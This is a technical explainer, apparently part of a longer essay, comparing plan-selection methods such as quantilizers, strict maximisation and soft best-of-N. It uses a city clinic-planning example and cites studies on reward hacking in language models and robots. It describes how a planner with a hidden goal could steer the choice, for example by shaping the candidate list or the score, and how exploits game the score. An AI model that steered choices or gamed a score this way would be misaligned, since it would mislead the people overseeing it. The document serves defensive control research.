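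## What each method costs in plan quality

Picking a plan uniformly at random gives the same average quality as letting a planner choose solely for its hidden goal. Other methods do better, and how much better depends on how much the city can trust its score. The table compares the methods for the standard example of 1,000 approved plans, in which quality and hidden value are unrelated. The last column shows the results if one of the 1,000 is an exploit, a plan that scores highest only because of a mistake in the scoring.

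| What picks the plan | Average quality | Average hidden value | Chance of picking an exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The planner, freely | 0 | 3.24 | Up to the planner |
| The planner, from the 10 best-scoring plans | 2.65 | 1.54 | Up to the planner |
| Strict maximum | 3.24 | 0 | 100% |
| Random draw from the top 1% | 2.65 | 0 | 10% |
| Random draw from the top 10% | 1.75 | 0 | 1% |
| Best-scoring of 10 random plans | 1.54 | 0 | 1% |
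| Uniform draw | 0 | 0 | 0.1% |

Choosing the highest-scoring of the 1,000 plans gives the city a quality of 3.24 and leaves the planner's hidden value at its average of 0. These figures are reversed when the planner picks its favourite. If the planner can pick only from the ten best-scoring plans, quality averages 2.65 and hidden value averages 1.54. A lottery among the same ten keeps the average quality at 2.65 and removes the planner's gain. Widening the lottery to the best 100 plans lowers average quality to 1.75.

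If one standard deviation of plan quality equals a minute of average travel time, a plan drawn at random from the top 1% makes residents' trips about 35 seconds longer than the best plan would, and one drawn from the top 10% makes them a minute and a half longer. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 that samples only ten plans picks the best of the ten. This takes very little scoring, but the result is 0.2 standard deviations worse than a draw from the top 10%.

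These losses are measured against an honest planner, which would return the plan worth 3.24. If there is a chance p that the planner chooses by its hidden goal, a free choice has an average quality of 3.24 × (1 − p). On quality alone, a random draw from the top 1% is better once p exceeds 18%. That threshold falls to 9% if each unit of hidden value also harms the city as much as losing a unit of quality. A strict maximum loses no quality at any p, provided the score is right.

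### When one plan exploits the score

If the exploit is actually an ordinary plan, with a true quality of 0, always choosing the highest-scoring plan yields 0, while a random draw from the top 1% still averages about 2.4.

Suppose instead that the exploit is a serious failure with a true quality of −20. The 1% draw then averages 0.4 and the 10% draw averages 1.5. The 10% draw is better than the 1% draw when the exploit's quality is below about −7.5, but a uniform draw is best only below about −190. If there were ten exploits, they would fill the entire top 1%, and the 1% draw would always select one.

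### When the score or the list favours the hidden goal

A plan's score and its hidden value may be correlated. For example, the developer might own land near bus stations, where clinics are also easy to reach. If the correlation is 0.5, a plan's hidden value averages half its score. The average hidden value is then 1.62 for a strict maximum, 1.3 for a draw from the top 1%, and 0.9 for a draw from the top 10%. None of this is steering, since an honest planner would have returned the same best plan. If the city still objects to the developer's gain, it can add a limit on sites with the same landowner to the review conditions, but it can only do this for interests it knows about. If the planner helped write the score, it may have created the correlation itself.

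A planner that chose freely would still get a hidden value of 3.24, and its plan would now have a respectable quality of 1.62. If the correlation were −0.5, its plan would have a quality of −1.62, worse than about 95% of the approved plans. A reviewer who compared it with a random sample would probably notice.

A planner that writes the candidate list can gain hidden value even if the city always takes the best-scoring plan on it. If the planner lists its 100 favourites out of the 1,000 plans, the chosen plan's quality averages 2.51 and its hidden value 1.75. If it lists only its ten favourites, quality falls to 1.54 and hidden value rises to 2.65. Those two figures are reversed when the planner instead chooses from the city's top ten.

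### How much an imperfect score can support

Ordinary noise in the scores is no reason to prefer a random draw. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, work out a simplified case in which true quality and score both follow bell curves. Taking the best-scoring candidate then achieves a fraction of the best possible quality equal to the correlation between score and true quality. With a correlation of 0.5, every method loses half its gain, and the strict maximum is still the best. In the standard example it gives 1.62, compared with 1.3 for the 1% draw and 0.9 for the 10% draw.

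The order can change when the largest errors belong to the plans with the highest scores. Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, prove how much damage this can do. Let σ be the standard deviation of the score's error across N candidates, and suppose that a method chooses evenly among the best k. The error can lower the average true gain by at most

σ × √(N/k − 1)

and some pattern of errors lowers it by exactly that much. For 1,000 plans, the square root is 3 for the top 10%, 9.9 for the top 1% and 31.6 for the single best plan. The table subtracts this worst case from the average score, with σ in units of the scores' own standard deviation.

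| Method | Guaranteed gain, σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw from the top 10% | 1.45 | 1.15 | 0.85 |
| Draw from the top 1% | 1.7 | 0.7 | −0.3 |
| Strict maximum | 0.1 | −3.1 | −6.2 |

The strict maximum does so badly because one plan can account for nearly all the error. If the score overrates a single plan by 3.2 and is correct for the other 999, σ is only 0.1. Once σ is as large as the spread of the scores, no selection method is guaranteed to do better than a uniform draw.

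Bakshi and Bose also find the rule with the best guarantee when only σ is known. It drops every plan that scores below a cut-off and gives each remaining plan a chance in proportion to how far its score exceeds the cut-off. In the standard example with σ = 0.2, this rule guarantees about 1.3 and the best quantilizer guarantees 1.2, so a city that prefers the quantilizer because it is simpler gives up little.

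The amount of data behind the score also limits how selective the city should be. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, consider a score based on people's comparisons between pairs of options. M comparisons involve at most 2M options, and in their model comparing two of them reveals nothing about a third. Selection can therefore gain no more than it would by finding the best of those 2M. In standard deviations, the gain is at most

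√(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the share of options relevant to the current task and K measures how far selection moves away from the base distribution. For a quantilizer, K = ln(1/q). With 100 comparisons and p = 1, the limit stops rising once q is below 1/201, so keeping less than the top half percent adds risk without raising it. Going from 100 comparisons to 10,000 raises the highest possible limit only from 3.3 to 4.5.

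Aouad and colleagues tested the formula on language models, using up to 300,000 comparisons that a large model made in place of people, and the formula fitted closely. The limit may be looser for clinic plans, because comparing two plans does reveal something about others with similar travel times.

### Why stronger selection can lower true quality

In best-of-N, the winning candidate's average score percentile rises with N, from the 80th when N is 4 to the 98th when N is 50. If scores near the top stop indicating quality, increasing N eventually makes the chosen plan worse.

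Suppose a plan's true quality equals its score percentile, from 0 to 1, except that plans in the top 5% are exploits worth 0. A single random plan averages 0.45. The highest-scoring of 4 random plans averages 0.62, and the highest-scoring of 10 averages 0.52. The highest-scoring of 50 averages only 0.07, because 92% of the time at least one of the 50 is an exploit. A quantilizer that picks at random from the top 31% averages 0.69, better than any of these.

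Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, describe four patterns that true quality can follow as selection gets stronger. It can keep rising, keep falling, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They state a theorem that it changes direction at most once, whatever the relation between score and true quality. That is too general. Suppose a plan at percentile u has a true quality of u − u¹⁰ + u¹⁰⁰, which rises, falls, and rises again very near the top. The average quality of best-of-N is then

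N/(N + 1) − N/(N + 10) + N/(N + 100)

This rises from 0.42 at N = 1 to 0.55 at N = 4, falls to 0.45 at N = 25, and rises again to 0.58 at N = 100. Best-of-N does have a single peak when true quality rises with the score up to some point and then falls, which is probably the usual case. But a city that tunes N should try values across the whole range instead of stopping at the first peak.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, study problems where every answer is either right or wrong. Best-of-N succeeds if the top-scoring right answer beats the top-scoring wrong one. With few candidates the group averages largely decide this, and with many candidates the spreads do. If both groups follow bell curves, and the wrong answers have a lower average but a wider spread, the wrong answers catch up at roughly

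N = exp((difference in averages)² / (2 × (difference in spreads)²))

Suppose sound clinic plans score 1 point higher on average than flawed ones, and their scores have a spread of 1. If the flawed plans' scores have a spread of 1.25, the best flawed plans score as high as the best sound ones at about 3,000 candidates. With a spread of 1.5, this happens at about 7. An N that seems safe can therefore be far too large if the estimate of the spread is modestly wrong.

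Yano and colleagues propose a stopping rule that needs no examples of known quality. It fits two bell curves to the scores and treats the group with the higher average as the right answers. If a flaw raises scores in general, as leaving out the flood walls might, the rule treats the flawed answers as the right ones.

### Tuning the strength of selection

Soft best-of-N replaces the strict choice of the top candidate with a lottery, in which each candidate's chance is proportional to

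e^(β × score)

At β = 0 every candidate is equally likely to be chosen, and as β grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-N. In the standard example, β = 1.75 gives an average quality of about 1.7, close to the average for a random draw from the top 10%.

The 10% draw picks a single exploit 1% of the time, however high it scores, while soft best-of-N with β = 1.75 picks it about 19% of the time if it scores 4 and almost always if it scores 10. The city can prevent this by replacing scores with percentiles, so that no plan can lead by more than 1. With percentiles and β = 10, the chance of picking the exploit falls to about 1%, and the average quality is about 1.5.

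HedgeTune, a tuning method from Khalaf and colleagues, takes a set of candidates whose scores and true quality the city knows, converts the scores to percentiles, and calculates the selection strength at which a further increase stops helping. For soft best-of-N, this is the β at which higher percentiles no longer go with higher quality among the plans the lottery tends to select.

One test of soft selection used 60,000 language-model answers to one prompt, with the relation between score and true quality reversed for the top-scoring answers. Even when the reversal affected only the top 5%, tuned soft selection beat ordinary best-of-N by about 10% once there were around 50 candidates. A second test used small scoring models trained on noisy comparisons. Some of their scores were misleading at every selection strength β, and the best setting was then β = 0, which ignores the score.

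Tuning requires a sample of plans whose quality is known. The city might get one by having its best experts study a few hundred plans in depth. The planner must not supply the quality judgements, because they determine how much influence the score has.

### Experiments with imperfect scores

The experiments on these methods test what happens when the score contains errors. None includes a planner with a hidden goal, so they give evidence about plan quality but not about steering.

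In 2019, Carey tested quantilizers on three simple games with misleading scores. One score rewarded a car for being far to the right, when the aim was to reach the finish quickly. Another rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, when the aim was to travel. In the third game, pinball, a player could score endlessly by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which Carey counted as cheating. The quantilizers learned to imitate the best-scoring human games, with cutoffs ranging from the top half to the top 1%.

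The quantilizers beat the score-maximising systems in all three games. In the maximisers' runs, the car parked on the hill, the hopping robot fell over and the pinball got trapped. But the quantilizers clearly beat plain imitation of all the human games only with the hopping robot, and only when they kept the top 1%. In the other two games they did somewhat worse than imitation. The theoretical guarantee applies only to pinball, so the result there is disappointing for the theory. A shortage of examples may explain part of it, since the top 1% of the 380 pinball games is only about four games, compared with 38 of the 3,835 hopping runs.

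Bakshi and Bose studied simulated robots that search for actions with a high score, which is learned from comparisons between pairs of short clips. A robot that only copied demonstrations opened a drawer in all 10 runs. The researchers then trained a score on 300 comparisons they made themselves. Their comparisons agreed with the true ranking on 97.6% of the pairs they could tell apart. A robot that searched hard for actions with a high score never opened the drawer in 20 runs.

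The trouble seems to come from the 55 pairs that the labeller couldn't tell apart. A planner's best candidates are often nearly equal, so it needs to rank pairs like these. Another of the researchers' scores predicted 88% of new comparisons correctly, yet its correlation with true performance was only 0.07 across the actions the planner was considering. A city should therefore test its score on the plans likely to rank near the top, because a score that is accurate on random pairs can still be useless for ranking the best plans.

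Selection worked better when the score was based on more comparisons. With 500 comparisons, picking the highest-scoring of 16 actions earned 530 points on the drawer task, compared with 755 for one action without selection. With 2,000 comparisons, selection was better at every number of actions tested.

The same paper also tests a cautious method that first checks how well the score orders 100 pairs of the planner's own proposals, then sets the strength of selection accordingly. It succeeded in every run of the drawer task and of a plate-sliding task. Its results were still 6% to 14% below those of the robot that copied demonstrations without searching, so on these tasks caution limited the loss but produced no gain. When the person who had labelled the training data also ranked the 100 pairs, the method relied too heavily on the score and opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 runs. An independent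 judge is safer, since a person is unlikely to catch errors that their own labels introduced into the score.

Yu and colleagues (April 2026) lower the scores of unusual candidate answers. They train a small network to predict how the scoring model represents typical answers, then subtract the network's prediction error from each candidate's score. The error is larger for answers unlike those the network has seen. A small language model wrote up to N = 512 answers to each question. The table shows the share of correct answers at the best N and at N = 512.

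| Questions | Score alone | Score with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| Harder mathematics | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| Mixed hard reasoning | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

On the two harder sets, ignoring the score and taking the most typical answer worked best, because the scoring model was so unreliable that using it at all made the results worse. Yu and colleagues attribute some of the benefit on the easier questions to filtering out answers in the wrong format, and that part may not carry over to clinic plans. The penalty alone also doesn't prevent steering, since a plan with four of the developer's sites needn't look more unusual than other approved plans.

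*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, from November 2026, measures safety separately from success in its robot experiments. A trained robot-control model proposes up to 75 short sequences of movements. A simulator predicts the result of each, scores it by giving safety and progress equal weight, and picks the best. The researchers deliberately introduced errors into the simulator, either by adding noise of about 10 centimetres to the predicted positions of objects or by making the simulated arm respond too weakly or too strongly. They ran 60 task cases ten times each.

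Without any selection, the robot completed 43.8% of runs safely and broke a safety rule in 10.3%. The table shows the results with 75 candidates.

| Simulator | Always the top score: safe completion, violations | Best soft setting: safe completion, violations |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 49.8%, 4.5% | Not tested |
| Noisy positions | 44.5%, 9.8% | 45.8%, 8.2% (β = 2) |
| Arm too weak | 48.7%, 7.8% | 53.0%, 5.2% (β = 16) |
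| Arm too strong | 47.8%, 9.5% | 52.2%, 7.2% (β = 8) |

With noisy positions, choosing from 75 candidates was barely better than using one. With the other two errors, soft selection raised safe completion 8 to 9 points above the baseline without selection. Most of that gain disappeared at β = 0.5, where the candidates' chances of being picked were so nearly equal that the score had little effect.

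The advantage of soft selection over always taking the top score is less certain. If the 600 runs per setting are independent, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between 48.7% and 53.0% about one time in seven. The table also shows the best of four β values for each error, which makes soft selection look better than it would with a β fixed in advance.

A larger N also made some dangerous choices more common. With noisy positions, a rule that considers only movements the simulator predicts to be safe would still select 95 unsafe movements with 5 candidates and 161 with 75. No rule that relies on the simulator's predictions can remove these, because the simulator rates them as safe.

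The researchers also tried changing the weights on safety and progress, using a method from *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) that combines several scores and sets their weights from a small sample with known quality. In one group of tasks involving people, new weights raised safe completion from 70% to 86%. But across all the tasks with a weak simulated arm, they lowered it from 54.2% under soft selection with the original weights to 48.8%.

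Combining scores works best when their errors are unrelated. Wang and colleagues' formula for choosing between two answers shows that if one score is right 84% of the time, combining ten equally good scores with independent errors gives the right answer 99.9% of the time. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, ten scores reach only 91%, and adding more never raises accuracy above about 92%. A city that buys ten scoring models trained on similar data may therefore gain little from the last eight.

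### Choosing a method

The choice of method depends mainly on whether the score covers everything important, whether anyone can list the approved plans, and whether the city has a source of plans it trusts.

| Situation | Suitable method |
|---|---|
| Complete score, and a proof of the best plan is feasible | Strict maximum with a tie-breaking rule |
| Complete score, but no such proof | A published solver with fixed settings and a fixed number of steps |
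| Partial score and a trusted base distribution | Quantilizer |
| Partial score, no trusted distribution, but a complete list | Draw from the better-scoring part of the list |
| No useful score, but a complete list | Uniform draw |
| Too many plans to list, but software can check each one | Random constraints, with a tie-breaking rule for any plans left |

When it isn't feasible to prove that a plan is optimal, a published solver may return a slightly worse plan than the planner would. But using the solver's plan prevents the planner from choosing among plans, which it could do if any plan within an optimality gap were accepted.

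Maximising a partial score is safe if the largest harm it misses is small enough. *when to use quantilization* compares two guarantees for tasks where a plan may also have large benefits that the score misses. Taking the best-scoring plan guarantees its score minus the largest possible harm, while drawing from the trusted distribution guarantees the average score minus the average harm. In the standard example, the best-scoring plan has the better guarantee if the largest possible harm exceeds the average harm by less than 3.24 standard deviations. A quantilizer can reasonably start by keeping the top 10% of plans, then lower q in stages.

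Drawing from a complete list requires more care, because most approved plans may share a flaw that reviewers missed. The random sample that experts study beforehand should come from the part of the list the city intends to draw from.

If the city has no reliable score, no complete list and no trusted source, and can check plans only by having people read them, a lottery among the planner's own proposals would leave the planner with most of its influence over which plan is chosen. The city could instead ask its own staff for several plans and pick one at random, accepting that it may be worse than the planner's. If only the planner can produce a workable plan, none of these methods removes its choice, and the city has to decide whether the task is worth doing while the planner keeps that choice.
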